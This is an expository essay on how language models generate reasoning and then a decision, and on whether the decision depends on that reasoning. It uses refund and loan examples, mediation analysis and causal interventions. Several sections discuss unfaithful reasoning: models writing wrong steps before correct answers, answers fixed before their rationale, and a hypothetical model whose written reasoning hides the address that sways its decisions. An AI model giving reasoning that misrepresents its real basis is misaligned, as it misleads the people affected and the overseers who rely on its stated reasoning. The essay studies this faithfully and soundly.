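# Reasoning first, then deciding: what two-stage generation in language models implies about dependence on the reasoning

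## How a model samples reasoning first and a decision second

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given any text, the network computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and a sampling program picks one. In 2022 researchers found that such models solve more multi-step problems if they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" that write such a chain, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before they answer.

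The reasoning a model writes before an answer isn't necessarily the basis for that answer, though people tend to assume it is. A model that handles refund requests might write half a page about the shop's policy and then decline a request. The half page may be why it declined, but the order of the text doesn't establish that. How the model generates the text explains why.

The input x is everything the model receives before it starts to write, including instructions, the question, documents and images. The reasoning r is the text the model generates before its decision y, which is the final answer, verdict or action.

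### One token at a time

According to Bryn Mawr College's course slides *20 LLMs* (2025), the model computes the probability of the next token from the text so far, and the program then samples a token from that distribution. The new token becomes part of the text, and the two steps repeat. Teaching material from Stanford University gives the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Once the answer contains "Charles", "Darwin" may become the most probable next token. Reasoning can influence a decision in the same way, over a much longer stretch of text.

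Most of these models are transformers. At every token position, a transformer computes a series of vectors, called hidden states, layer by layer, and a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier positions into each vector. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a strict left-to-right dependency, in which the prediction of a token can draw only on past context. So when the model computes the first token of the decision y, it can draw on every position of both the input x and the reasoning r, and on any information the hidden states at those positions carry, whether or not it is written out.

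How random the sampling is depends on a setting called the temperature, τ. The network's raw output is a score for each token, the logit l. The program divides each score by τ, exponentiates it, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. *SecInfer* (2025), a paper on defending models against malicious instructions hidden in their input, gives the formula:

p(token i) = exp(lᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ / τ)

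At τ = 1 the probabilities are the ones the network learned. Suppose "decline" then has probability 0.9 and "approve" 0.1. At τ = 0.5 "decline" rises to about 0.99, and at τ = 2 it falls to 0.75. As τ approaches zero, the program always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding, so the same x yields the same r and the same y every time. Many programs also discard improbable tokens before sampling, because these can make the text incoherent. Slides from the University of Washington give an example sampled from the full distribution: "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel."

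Temperature acts on each token in turn. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* that this only approximates sharpening the distribution over whole texts, and that sampling from the sharpened distribution would take too much computation. In the formulas below, p is the distribution that a run actually samples from, after temperature and any discarding of tokens.

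### Grouping the tokens into two stages

Number the generated tokens t₁ to tₙ. The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of the whole text into one factor per token:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor on the right corresponds to one pass through the cycle of computing and sampling. Now let the first k tokens be the reasoning, counting the marker that closes it, and let the rest be the decision. The first k factors multiply to p(r | x). The remaining factors all have x and the whole of r to the right of the bar, and they multiply to p(y | x, r). Therefore:

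p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

The first factor is the reasoning stage and the second is the decision stage. The same network, with the same parameters, computes both stages. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, reach the same equation for a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, and Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, write it with the input split into an instruction and a question.

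An invented case with numbers will be useful. A customer asks for a refund forty days after buying an item that arrived faulty, and the shop's policy allows thirty days. Suppose that the model can write only two reasoning texts: r₁ dwells on the deadline, r₂ on the fault. It writes r₁ with probability 0.7 and r₂ with probability 0.3. After r₁ it declines with probability 0.9, after r₂ with probability 0.2. In 1,000 runs one would then expect:

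| | Decline | Approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ (deadline) | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| r₂ (fault) | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The bottom row gives p(y | x), the probability of each decision whatever the reasoning. It is a sum over reasoning texts, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it:

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

For "decline" this comes to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

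No single run computes that 0.69. A run draws one reasoning text, say r₁, and then declines with probability 0.9. The other text does not affect that decision. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) observe in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* that, in real models too, one completion shows one reasoning text, but not how much support its answer would get from all the others the model could have written.

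No one could compute the sum for a real model either, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token texts is a one followed by 5,000 zeros. *Thinking Without Words* (2026), which trains models to reason in invented tokens, calls the sum intractable and works around it. The usual substitute is to run the model repeatedly and count how often it gives each answer. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) do this with 16 continuations from a given point in the model's reasoning. Sixteen runs give a coarse estimate. If the true probability is 0.69, the standard error is about 0.12. Across sixteen open models, they also found that a higher temperature kept more answers in contention and delayed the point after which the leading answer stopped changing. Its effect on accuracy varied from model to model.

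### The same distribution in the other order

The chain rule is an identity. It holds for any joint distribution, and it holds in any order, so it is just as true that:

p(r, y | x) = p(y | x) p(r | x, y)

The second factor here is the probability of a reasoning text given the decision that came after it. Bayes' rule supplies it from quantities already on the table:

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

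*RAVR* (2025) uses this rule in a training method to describe which reasoning paths lead to an answer already known to be right. In the refund case, 630 of the 690 refusals followed r₁, so p(r₁ | x, decline) is about 0.91. Of the 310 approvals, 70 followed r₁, or about 0.23.

A second machine could use these numbers in the opposite order. It first draws the decision, declining with probability 0.69, and then draws a reasoning text, choosing r₁ with probability 0.91 if it declined and 0.23 if it approved. Over 1,000 runs it fills the table with the same four numbers, but its reasoning cannot have influenced the decision, because the decision was drawn first. Nobody could use a log of inputs, reasoning texts and decisions, however long, to tell which machine produced it.

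They differ in the order of sampling, which the equation does not specify. An ordinary language model generates r token by token before the first token of y, and that order alone makes r available to the decision.

The model can't easily work backwards from a fixed y to r. Hu and colleagues explain that the probability of a complete text is easy to evaluate, but the probabilities needed to write r token by token towards a fixed y are hard to compute. One could get such samples by brute force, running the model forwards many times and keeping the runs that end in "decline". Telling a model to answer first and explain afterwards is different, because the instruction changes x and produces a new joint distribution in which the model draws the answer with no written reasoning before it. In tests by Yu and colleagues, answering first reduced a left-to-right model's accuracy by up to 67% in relative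 terms.

Printed order reliably matches sampling order only in autoregressive models, which write from left to right. Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) logged when each token became permanent in such models. They called a response answer-first if the answer became permanent before the median token of the reasoning printed ahead of it. With 512 positions to fill, 73.9% of LLaDA-8B's responses to competition mathematics problems were answer-first. On grade-school problems, adding an instruction to think step by step raised the share from 15.9% to 24.5%. *Rethinking Reasoning with MDLMs* (2025) describes cases in which a wrong answer appeared first and a rationale for it afterwards.

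An autoregressive model cannot do this with its visible tokens. But Yeom and colleagues caution that a log of when tokens appear does not show the order of the computations inside the network, and this applies to autoregressive models too.

### Where the reasoning ends

Arzhantsev and colleagues call the cut between r and y "only a parsing convention", since the model assigns probabilities to the whole sequence and somebody then divides it. A marker usually shows where to divide it. In the common format, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes it, a pair of tags encloses the reasoning and the answer follows the closing tag. The tags give everyone the same place to cut, but they do not guarantee that the decision comes after it. In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), a scheme for labelling reasoning sentences has a label for explicit statements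 of the final answer, which also covers earlier sentences of the reasoning that already contain that answer.

In the refund case, the model might write: "The order is forty days old and the policy allows thirty. The policy makes no exception for faults. So I will decline." It then writes the closing marker, followed by the single word "Declined."

If the boundary is at the marker, r ends with "So I will decline" and the decision stage only copies it. The probability of declining given x and r is very close to one. If the last sentence were changed to "So I will approve", the decision would almost certainly flip. Here y depends on r about as strongly as it can, but we learn very little from this because r already states the decision.

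Suppose the boundary is one sentence earlier. The reasoning is then the two sentences about the deadline and the policy, and the decision stage begins with the word "So". The probability of declining is now perhaps 0.9, as in the table. Dependence on r now means that the considerations affect the outcome. If the model would write "So I will decline" after any considerations at all, y does not depend on r with this boundary, even though the first boundary showed almost total dependence for the same text.

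The algebra makes it plain that only the grouping has changed. Write c for the considerations and s for the sentence that announces the outcome. The probability of the whole is:

p(c | x) · p(s | x, c) · p(y | x, c, s)

The first cut puts the first two factors in the reasoning stage, and the second cut puts the last two in the decision stage. A claim about whether a decision depends on the reasoning is therefore incomplete without a definition of where the reasoning ends.

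Experimenters can also move the boundary between reasoning and answer themselves. To speed up generation, Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026), in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, insert the end-of-thinking marker after a chosen number of reasoning tokens, so that the model starts drafting its answer from partial reasoning. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues instead let the model continue reasoning from the chosen point until it finishes on its own. The two procedures measure different things, though either result might be called "the answer so far". The first gives the decision with the rest of the reasoning cut off, while the second averages over all the reasoning that might still come. A model halfway through a long multiplication might answer wrongly if interrupted, but correctly in nearly every run if left to finish.

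### Whether the decision depends on the reasoning

Sampling the reasoning r before the answer y makes r available when the model answers, but neither this order nor the notation p(y | x, r) shows that the answer depends on r. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) comes close to inferring dependence from the notation when it moves from the factorisation to the statement that the chain of thought mediates between the input and the final answer. *CALR* (2026), which concerns models whose intermediate reasoning consists of visual representations instead of written words, treats use as a separate requirement, met only if disabling the intermediate result changes the distribution over answers.

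A model can sample its reasoning r first and then sample its decision y with r in view, without y depending on r. Suppose the refund model declined with probability 0.69 whether it had written r₁ or r₂. It would still write its reasoning first, every equation above would still hold, and 690 customers in 1,000 would still be refused a refund. But given the input, the decision would be independent of the reasoning, and the text about deadlines and faults would not affect any customer's refund.

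## What the factorisation establishes about dependence and what it leaves open

The factorisation p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) p(y | x, r) allows the decision y to depend on the reasoning r but does not require it. The decision stage can be constant in r, just as f(a, b) = 2a does not change with b. This is why the refund model still satisfied the factorisation even though its decisions did not depend on its reasoning. The factorisation also leaves open whether the input x affects the decision directly or only through the reasoning.

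### Two independence conditions

At one extreme, the reasoning makes no difference. For a given input x, the decision stage then gives the same probabilities after any two reasoning texts r and r′:

p(y | x, r) = p(y | x, r′) = p(y | x)

In the language of probability, y is independent of r given x. This is *no dependence on the reasoning*.

At the other extreme, two inputs x and x′ lead to the same probabilities whenever the reasoning text is the same:

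p(y | x, r) = p(y | x′, r) = p(y | r)

Here y is independent of x given r. The input affects y only by changing which reasoning the model writes. This is *full mediation*, a term from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits a treatment's effect into a direct part and a part that runs through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) describes the direct part as what remains when one varies the treatment and holds the mediator fixed, and under full mediation this part is zero.

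The two conditions are easy to confuse because they differ only in which variable follows the bar, and papers assign the letters differently. The statement Y ⊥ Z | X, for example, means that Y is independent of Z given X. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use Z for the instruction and X for the reasoning, so the statement expresses full mediation, which is what they want. *CALR* uses x for the question and z for the intermediate reasoning. With those letters, the same statement would mean that the answer is independent of the reasoning given the question, which both papers aim to prevent.

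The no-dependence and full-mediation conditions are not opposites. A model that approves 40% of loan applications at random, regardless of the application and the reasoning it has written, satisfies both. Many models will satisfy neither. So an experiment showing that the reasoning makes a difference rules out the no-dependence condition but doesn't establish full mediation.

Both conditions also need a stated range for r. If r could be any text, hardly any model would count as independent of its reasoning, since pasting in "ignore the application and approve it" would probably change the decision. It is more useful to restrict r to the kind of reasoning the model might write.

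### Three models with the same approval rates

Suppose a bank uses a model to assess two loan applications, x and x′. The model writes favourable reasoning about x with probability 0.6 and about x′ with probability 0.2, and otherwise writes unfavourable reasoning. Consider three models that share this reasoning stage and differ only in the decision stage. The middle columns give the probability of approval after each kind of reasoning.

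| | x, favourable | x, unfavourable | x′, favourable | x′, unfavourable | Approval rate, x | Approval rate, x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Model C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Model A's decision depends only on the application, not on the reasoning it wrote (no dependence). Model B approves exactly when its reasoning is favourable, whatever the application (full mediation). Model C's decision depends on both the application and the reasoning. Its approval rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 for x and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 for x′.

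All three models produce the same mixture of reasoning texts and the same approval rate, so an auditor can tell them apart only by matching each decision with the reasoning before it. In 100 runs on x, one would expect each model to produce 60 favourable texts and 40 unfavourable ones. Model A would approve after 36 of the favourable texts and 24 of the unfavourable ones, Model B after all 60 and none of the 40, and Model C after 48 and 12.

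The auditor also has to keep the two applications separate. Model A ignores its reasoning, but if we pool 100 runs on each application, approval follows 40 of the 80 favourable texts (50%) and 40 of the 120 unfavourable ones (33%). This difference arises because the stronger application produces both more favourable texts and more approvals. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) warns that reasoning can be "sufficient", meaning that knowing it reduces our uncertainty about the answer, even when the model answers straight from the prompt.

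Real logs are harder to use than this one. Long reasoning texts almost never repeat, so someone has to group them by kind. For some inputs, the model may also write the same kind of reasoning every time, and then we can't tell from the log what the model would have decided after a different kind.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, built a small example of that problem. They trained small transformers on arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 96, so that −1 becomes 96. A typical line reads 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. A model could get the 96 from the middle expression (stepwise reasoning) or straight from the first expression (skip-step reasoning). The two methods always agree on correct lines, so both would fit clean training data perfectly. They give different answers only if someone changes the middle expression.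 If 18 becomes 50, a stepwise model answers 31, while a skip-step model still answers 96.

The experiments produced both stepwise reasoning, which is a case of full mediation, and skip-step reasoning, which is a case of no dependence. Models trained on clean lines learned to work stepwise. When the share of training lines with a corrupted middle number passed a threshold, the models learned to skip that number, and changing it then barely altered their answers. The architecture, text layout and factorisation were the same in both cases.

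The same ambiguity arises with ordinary language tasks. One test in *Breaking the Chain* (2026) has a model mark each entry of a grading rubric true or false for a student's answer, and then give a score. A score that agrees with the rubric entries may still be based directly on the student's answer, so the test flips entries and checks whether the score changes to match.

### Four causal structures

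*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possibilities into four causal structures according to what affects the answer.

| Structure | What affects the decision | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | The reasoning only | Model B |
| Common cause | The input only | Model A |
| Full connection | Both | Model C |
| Isolation | Neither | Approves 40% at random |

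They describe full connection as the default for an autoregressive model, because the network contains paths to the decision from both the input and the reasoning. Training determines how much each path affects the decision. If one path has almost no effect, the network behaves like one of the other structures, and it can behave like different structures on different tasks.

To find out which structure a model follows, Bao and colleagues changed either the reasoning or the instruction while holding the other fixed. They replaced the reasoning with a correct worked solution or a corrupted copy of the model's own text. They corrupted the copy by putting in random digits for mathematics problems and by negating the last third of the statements for logic problems. They changed the instruction by having GPT-4 reword it or by adding a hint that a wrong answer was correct. If a change altered accuracy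 by a statistically significant amount, they drew an arrow from whatever they had changed to the answer.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's dependence on its reasoning varied by task. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, it scored 74.2% with its own reasoning, 100% with correct reasoning and 1.8% with corrupted reasoning, and changing the instruction made almost no difference. The researchers classed this as a causal chain. On the addition of long numbers, it scored 78.2% with its own reasoning and 76.4% with corrupted reasoning, but a wrong hint cut accuracy to 22.8%. They classed this as a common cause. In about 65% of the additions they examined, the model wrote incorrect steps and then the correct sum. Across four models and six tasks, they found ten full connections, five common causes, five isolations and only four causal chains.

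The labels "causal chain" and "isolation" overstate what the experiments show. The researchers varied the wording of the instruction and added hints, but they kept the question itself the same. A "causal chain" therefore means only that hints and rewording had no significant effect once the reasoning was in place. It does not establish full mediation, because a different question might still have changed the answer. "Isolation" is more misleading, because the answer may come straight from the question, which is part of x, and that would be a direct route from input to decision. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this possibility in *Correlation or Causation* when they compare such a model to one that has memorised answers.

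Whether an effect is significant also depends on the number of questions. Wrong hints lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on 600 questions from the logic benchmark ProofWriter and by 2.5 points on 204 questions from FOLIO, another logic benchmark, but only the smaller effect was significant. A missing arrow may therefore just mean that there were too few questions to detect an effect. Bao and colleagues also say that every model they tested mixes the structures to some extent.

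Fu, Bao and colleagues extended the method to reasoning models and found causal chains in 63% of model-task pairs, compared with 30% for ordinary models. This suggests that reasoning models rely more on what they write. But the labels also depend on the intervention. GPT-4 on GSM8K was labelled a causal chain in the 2024 study and an isolation in the later one. The later study used corrupted reasoning and wrong hints but no longer tested correct solutions or rewording.

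The later study also split these models' reasoning into a long "thinking" text and the much shorter, tidier steps that follow it. On multiplication, corrupting the steps lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 99% to 65.2%, while corrupting the thinking lowered it only to 98.8%. Given the steps, the thinking had little effect on accuracy.

### Whether faithful reasoning means full mediation

Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model really reached its decision, but they don't agree on a more exact definition. Wang, Yao and colleagues propose full mediation, under which the reasoning is faithful if p(y | x, r) = p(y | r). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which concerns models that turn images and instructions into actions, sets a stricter condition. Each stage of the reasoning may depend only on the stage before it, and the action only on the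 last stage. The paper calls this the strongest form of behavioural faithfulness because the model then produces the action through the reasoning and not alongside it.

The definition appeals to anyone who has to check decisions because, if it held for the bank's model, no detail of an application could change the decision without first changing the reasoning text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* has a related requirement, "completeness", that the reasoning capture everything in the prompt that bears on the answer.

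But a decision may need the input for good reasons. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of Australia, and the reasoning ends "so it must be Canberra". The model should answer B if Canberra is option B, and D if someone reorders the options and Canberra becomes D. The reasoning is the same both times but the decision is different, so the model violates full mediation, even though the choice of Canberra came entirely from the reasoning. The same happens if the reasoning ends with "the second applicant" and the decision has to give a name, or if the input asks for a reply in French.

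Wang, Yao and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the input helps a model interpret its reasoning, and that a model could produce poor reasoning that merely states the answer if the reasoning alone had to determine it. Their method stops the answer from drawing directly on the question but leaves the answer options visible and, in true-or-false tasks, the statement the model has to judge.

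One can defend the definition by dividing the input in the same way. Let m be the material that the decision stage needs in order to express a conclusion, such as the options or the required format, and let q be the rest of the input. The requirement then becomes:

p(y | q, m, r) = p(y | m, r)

The Canberra model passes, but someone still has to decide what belongs in m. In a true-or-false task, m includes the statement being judged, and a model may be able to judge that statement from stored knowledge without any reasoning.

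*CASE* kept the reasoning, swapped the question, and scored how much the answer changed on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, its method lowered the score from 0.358 to 0.002 on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On StrategyQA, where the statement stayed visible, the score rose from 0.382 to 0.480. The score can't distinguish between two explanations for this rise. The model could have been bypassing its reasoning, or it could have been applying the reasoning correctly to a new statement, since the facts that make "Aristotle owned a laptop" false make "Aristotle never owned a laptop" true.

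Another defence is to put the last step into the reasoning, so that it ends "Canberra is option B, so the answer is B". The decision stage then needs nothing from the input, but all it does is copy the answer. A model whose entire reasoning was the letter B would also satisfy full mediation. Full mediation therefore excludes some faithful reasoning and accepts some text that no one would call reasoning.

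Wang, Yao and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of the written reasoning, but their proof concerns the hidden states at the reasoning's positions. Once those states are fixed, their method gives the answer no direct access to the blocked part of the input. The model computed those states with access to the full input, however, so two applications might produce the same written reasoning but different hidden states, and receive different decisions.

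A weaker requirement avoids the Canberra problem. It is one of two that *CALR* sets, the other being that the intermediate reasoning must contain a valid derivation for the problem. The intermediate reasoning has to affect the answer while the question stays the same, but the model may go on using the question. For written reasoning, we can put this as:

p(y | x, r) ≠ p(y | x, r′) for some r and r′ that the model might write

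Models B and C meet this requirement, and Model A does not. The requirement corresponds to what *Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls "necessity", meaning that a change in the reasoning changes the answer.

It matters that r′ is other reasoning and not a blank. *CALR* reports tests on RoT, a system that reasons in vectors instead of words. Deleting or scrambling the vectors cut its accuracy from 43% to 1%, but replacing them with vectors from a different problem left it at 42%. The system needed reasoning vectors in that position, but it hardly mattered which problem they came from. Researchers who only deleted the reasoning would have seen strong dependence without learning that vectors from another problem worked almost as well.

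The weaker requirement is easy to meet, since a shift in the approval rate from 0.60 to 0.61 would be enough. It also doesn't cover whether the decision depends on the right parts of the reasoning, which Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) address in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. They treat the problem as a legitimate influence on every step and on the answer. For each step, they use a language model to identify the smallest set of earlier steps that would justify it given the problem. They count dependence on those steps as faithful and dependence on any other earlier step as unfaithful.

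As a check, Qwen3-30B was given its own earlier answer, told that an expert considered it correct, and instructed not to mention this. The unfaithful share of the final answer's dependence rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on the MATH benchmark, and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder benchmark. So the measure responds to hidden help, but only slightly.

Model A's decision doesn't depend on any step of the reasoning, so the faithful and unfaithful dependence of its answer are both zero, and the share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Liu and colleagues' definition is useful for a model that relies on its reasoning, but showing that a model does so requires another test.

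### From "conditioned on" to "explains"

The order of generation alone does not show which pathway dominates a model's decision. People often argue that the reasoning explains the decision because it comes first and the decision is conditioned on it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a paper on models that choose actions such as a direction of travel, argues similarly when it places the reasoning on the causal path to the decision because the model generates the reasoning first and conditions the decision on it. But the paper also aims to find out which pathway dominates.

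The premise about order is true of models that write from left to right, so the written decision cannot have influenced the written reasoning. The input could still have influenced both, as in Model A.

The premise about conditioning can mean that the reasoning is available to the decision stage, which the order of generation guarantees. It can also mean that the decision responds to the reasoning, so that different reasoning would have led to different probabilities. The argument works only with the second meaning. In Model A, the reasoning is always available but the decision never responds to it, so the conclusion is false for Model A.

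Even if we grant responsiveness and full mediation, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose Model B writes unfavourable reasoning more often when the applicant lives in a poor district, but the reasoning mentions only income. The model then approves the loan exactly when the reasoning is favourable. A rejected applicant who read the reasoning would conclude that they needed a higher income, when a different address might have got them the loan.

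*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) describes two lines of research that would lead to different conclusions about Model B. The first counts reasoning as faithful if changing it changes the answer, and Model B meets that standard. In the second, researchers plant a misleading cue in the input and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue when the cue sways the answer. Model B would fail this kind of test because the address sways its decisions but never appears in its reasoning.

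*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives criteria closer to what people usually mean by an explanation. The reasoning should cover the parts of the internal computation that matter causally, so that a reader can rely on it to predict what the model will do, but it can leave out the rest. A reader of Model B's reasoning would wrongly predict that two applicants with the same income have the same chance of a loan.

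Conversely, Model A might write down exactly the features of the application that lead it to approve or decline, even though the text has no effect on the decision. According to *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, some researchers hold that reasoning can be faithful without directly causing the answer. If they are right, evidence that the reasoning has no effect on the decision doesn't prove that the reasoning is false. But if the reasoning has no effect, correcting an error in it would not correct the decision.

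## Why replacing the reasoning counts as a causal intervention

An experimenter can test whether correcting the reasoning would correct the decision by editing the reasoning text and letting the model continue from the edited version. This edit is an intervention, so it tests cause and effect directly. A log of ordinary runs usually can't do this, because two things often occur together without either causing the other. For one language model and one input, however, the log and the experiment give the same probability of each decision given the reasoning text.

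### Conditioning and intervening

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between observing a value and setting it with an espresso machine whose gauge shows the boiler pressure. When a working gauge reads zero, the pressure is close to zero. If someone breaks the gauge and forces it to zero, the pressure stays as it was. The do-notation, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes the two cases. The expression p(pressure | reading = 0) describes the pressure when the gauge happens to read zero, and p(pressure | do(reading = 0)) describes the pressure when someone sets the reading to zero.

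In the same way, p(y | x, r) describes the decisions in runs where the model happened to write r. The expression p(y | x, do(r)) describes the decisions when someone puts r there, whatever the model would have written. For a fixed model the two are equal:

p(y | x, do(r)) = p(y | x, r)

The proof needs a list of everything that can affect the decision. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats a language model as a deterministic function of its tokens and a supply of random numbers. Let w be the model's parameters, u the random numbers that the sampler uses in the reasoning stage, and v those that it uses in the decision stage. Then:

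r = g(x, w, u)

y = f(x, r, w, v)

Hidden states don't need a separate term, because the network computes them from x and r. If someone pastes in a text that the model could have written, the network computes the same hidden states at those positions as if the model had written it, apart from rounding.

Intervening deletes the first equation and puts the chosen text r into the second, so the decision varies only with v. Conditioning keeps both equations and discards every run in which the reasoning is not r, which restricts u to the values that produce r. But the sampler draws v afresh, so v has the same distribution in the remaining runs as in all runs. Either way, the probability of y is the probability that v takes a value for which f(x, r, w, v) = y.

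The result also follows from the factorisation p(r | x) p(y | x, r). Intervening on the reasoning r removes the first factor and leaves the second, a rule Kaddour and colleagues call the truncated factorisation.

The proof relies on knowing how the text is generated, which no log can show. The machine described earlier draws a refund decision first and then picks a reasoning text to match. Its log is the same as the language model's, and it refuses in 90% of its runs with r₁ (the text about the deadline). But if someone replaced its reasoning with r₁ in every run, it would refuse in only 69% of them, because it would already have drawn the decision. Bao and colleagues make the more general point that different causal structures can produce the same observations but respond differently to interventions.

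### One input and many inputs

The ordinary refund model declines with probability 0.9 after r₁ and 0.2 after r₂, the text about the fault. With enough runs on that one input, anyone can estimate both probabilities from the log. By the equality, the difference of 0.7 is the effect of having r₁ in place instead of r₂, so measuring it doesn't require pasting in either text.

This stops working when a log mixes inputs. Model A's decision does not depend on its reasoning, but in its pooled log, approval was still more common after favourable reasoning, because the loan application affected both the reasoning and the decision. A common cause like this is called a *confounder*.

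To get the effect of the reasoning, one computes the approval rate for each application separately and then averages over applications, a method known as back-door adjustment:

p(y | do(r)) = Σₓ p(x) p(y | x, r)

With the two applications equally common, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 for both favourable and unfavourable reasoning, so the difference disappears.

The model must also stay the same. Suppose the bank switched in June to a stricter model that also writes more unfavourable reasoning. In a log of the whole year, unfavourable reasoning would be correlated with rejection even if neither model's decisions depended on its reasoning. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) analyses logs in which users choose between models, and an unrecorded trait of the user affects both the choice and how well the output serves them. The paper assumes that this trait no longer affects the output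 once the input and the model are fixed, because the system keeps no memory of the user.

Replacing only the reasoning automatically meets both conditions. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* justifies its test this way, since the images, instructions and parameters all stay unchanged.

The word "causal" has another use in this literature. In *CausalFlip*, Wang and colleagues call chain of thought "essentially correlational instead of causal". They mean that the model picks each step because it is a likely continuation, perhaps based on superficial word associations, without grounding it in the real causes of what the question is about. Reasoning with this flaw can still cause the decision that follows it.

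### Where the equality fails

The equality holds for r as a whole. It does not carry over to a single sentence of r, because earlier sentences affect both that sentence and the decision. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) formalises such a step-by-step process.

Suppose the refund model begins its reasoning with the deadline in 70% of runs and with the fault in 30%, and only this opening affects its decision. It later adds "Rules are rules" in 80% of the runs that begin with the deadline and 10% of the others. It will then decline in 86% of the runs that contain the sentence and 44% of those that don't, even though the sentence has no effect on the decision. Comparing only runs with identical text up to the point where the sentence may appear removes this difference.

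Using a summary in place of r causes a different problem. Some services might show users a summary and hide the full reasoning. The full reasoning then affects both the summary and the decision, so the summary may predict the decision well even though editing it would not change the decision. Grouping long texts by kind carries a similar risk, because two texts that both count as "about the deadline" may differ in another sentence that affects the decision.

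Selecting runs by their outcome can create an association between reasoning and decision where none existed. Suppose a refund model declines with probability 0.69 whatever it writes, and its developer deletes every run in which the decision seems to clash with the reasoning. Of 1,000 runs, about 483 deadline texts with refusals and 93 fault texts with approvals remain. The reasoning perfectly predicts the decision in these remaining runs, but replacing it would not change the probability of a refusal.

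Finally, the proof assumes that only the text carries information from the reasoning stage to the decision stage. An agent that saves a note to a file while it reasons, and reads the file before it acts, breaks this assumption. A faulty sampler that used the same random numbers in both stages would also break it, since v would no longer be independent of u. Some models reason in vectors that they never convert into words. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies such models and intervenes on the vectors. If such a model also printed an explanation, replacing it would not change the vectors.

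### Reasoning as evidence about an author

Replacing r is a causal intervention on the model. But the model learned p(y | x, r) largely from human texts, in which the author's existing beliefs are a common cause of the reasoning and the conclusion.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a game to show what can go wrong. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records omit where the prize was. Every choice in them leads to a prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half. It has treated its own random choice as evidence of knowledge that only the expert had, an error Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

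Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to language models and conclude that conditioning on a word the model generated differs from intervening on it. This is consistent with the equality, which describes the trained network. Their inequality concerns the process that produced the training text, in which people wrote with intentions and knowledge that the text doesn't fully reveal.

Let q be the distribution of texts that people write, and a the author's beliefs. Then:

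q(y | x, r) = Σₐ q(a | x, r) q(y | x, r, a)

q(y | x, do(r)) = Σₐ q(a | x) q(y | x, r, a)

In the first line, the reasoning is evidence about the author who wrote it. In the second, someone gives the reasoning to an author who didn't write it, so it isn't evidence of what that author believes.

Suppose half of a shop's clerks are strict and always decline late refunds, while the other half are lenient and always approve them. Strict clerks mention the deadline in 90% of their notes and lenient clerks in 10%. No clerk's decision depends on the note. Among the notes that mention the deadline, 90% are followed by a refusal, but if the manager handed such a note to a clerk chosen at random, the chance of refusal would be 50%.

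A model that has learned from these notes will decline with probability 0.9 after a note that mentions the deadline and 0.1 after one that doesn't. Replacing its note can therefore have a large effect on its decision, although the clerks' notes had no effect on theirs. So an experiment can find strong dependence on the reasoning without showing that the model follows the argument. The model may instead be inferring what kind of person would write the note and what that person would decide. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes prompting as conditioning a predictive model on the existence of certain text in the world, from which the model infers what probably produced that text.

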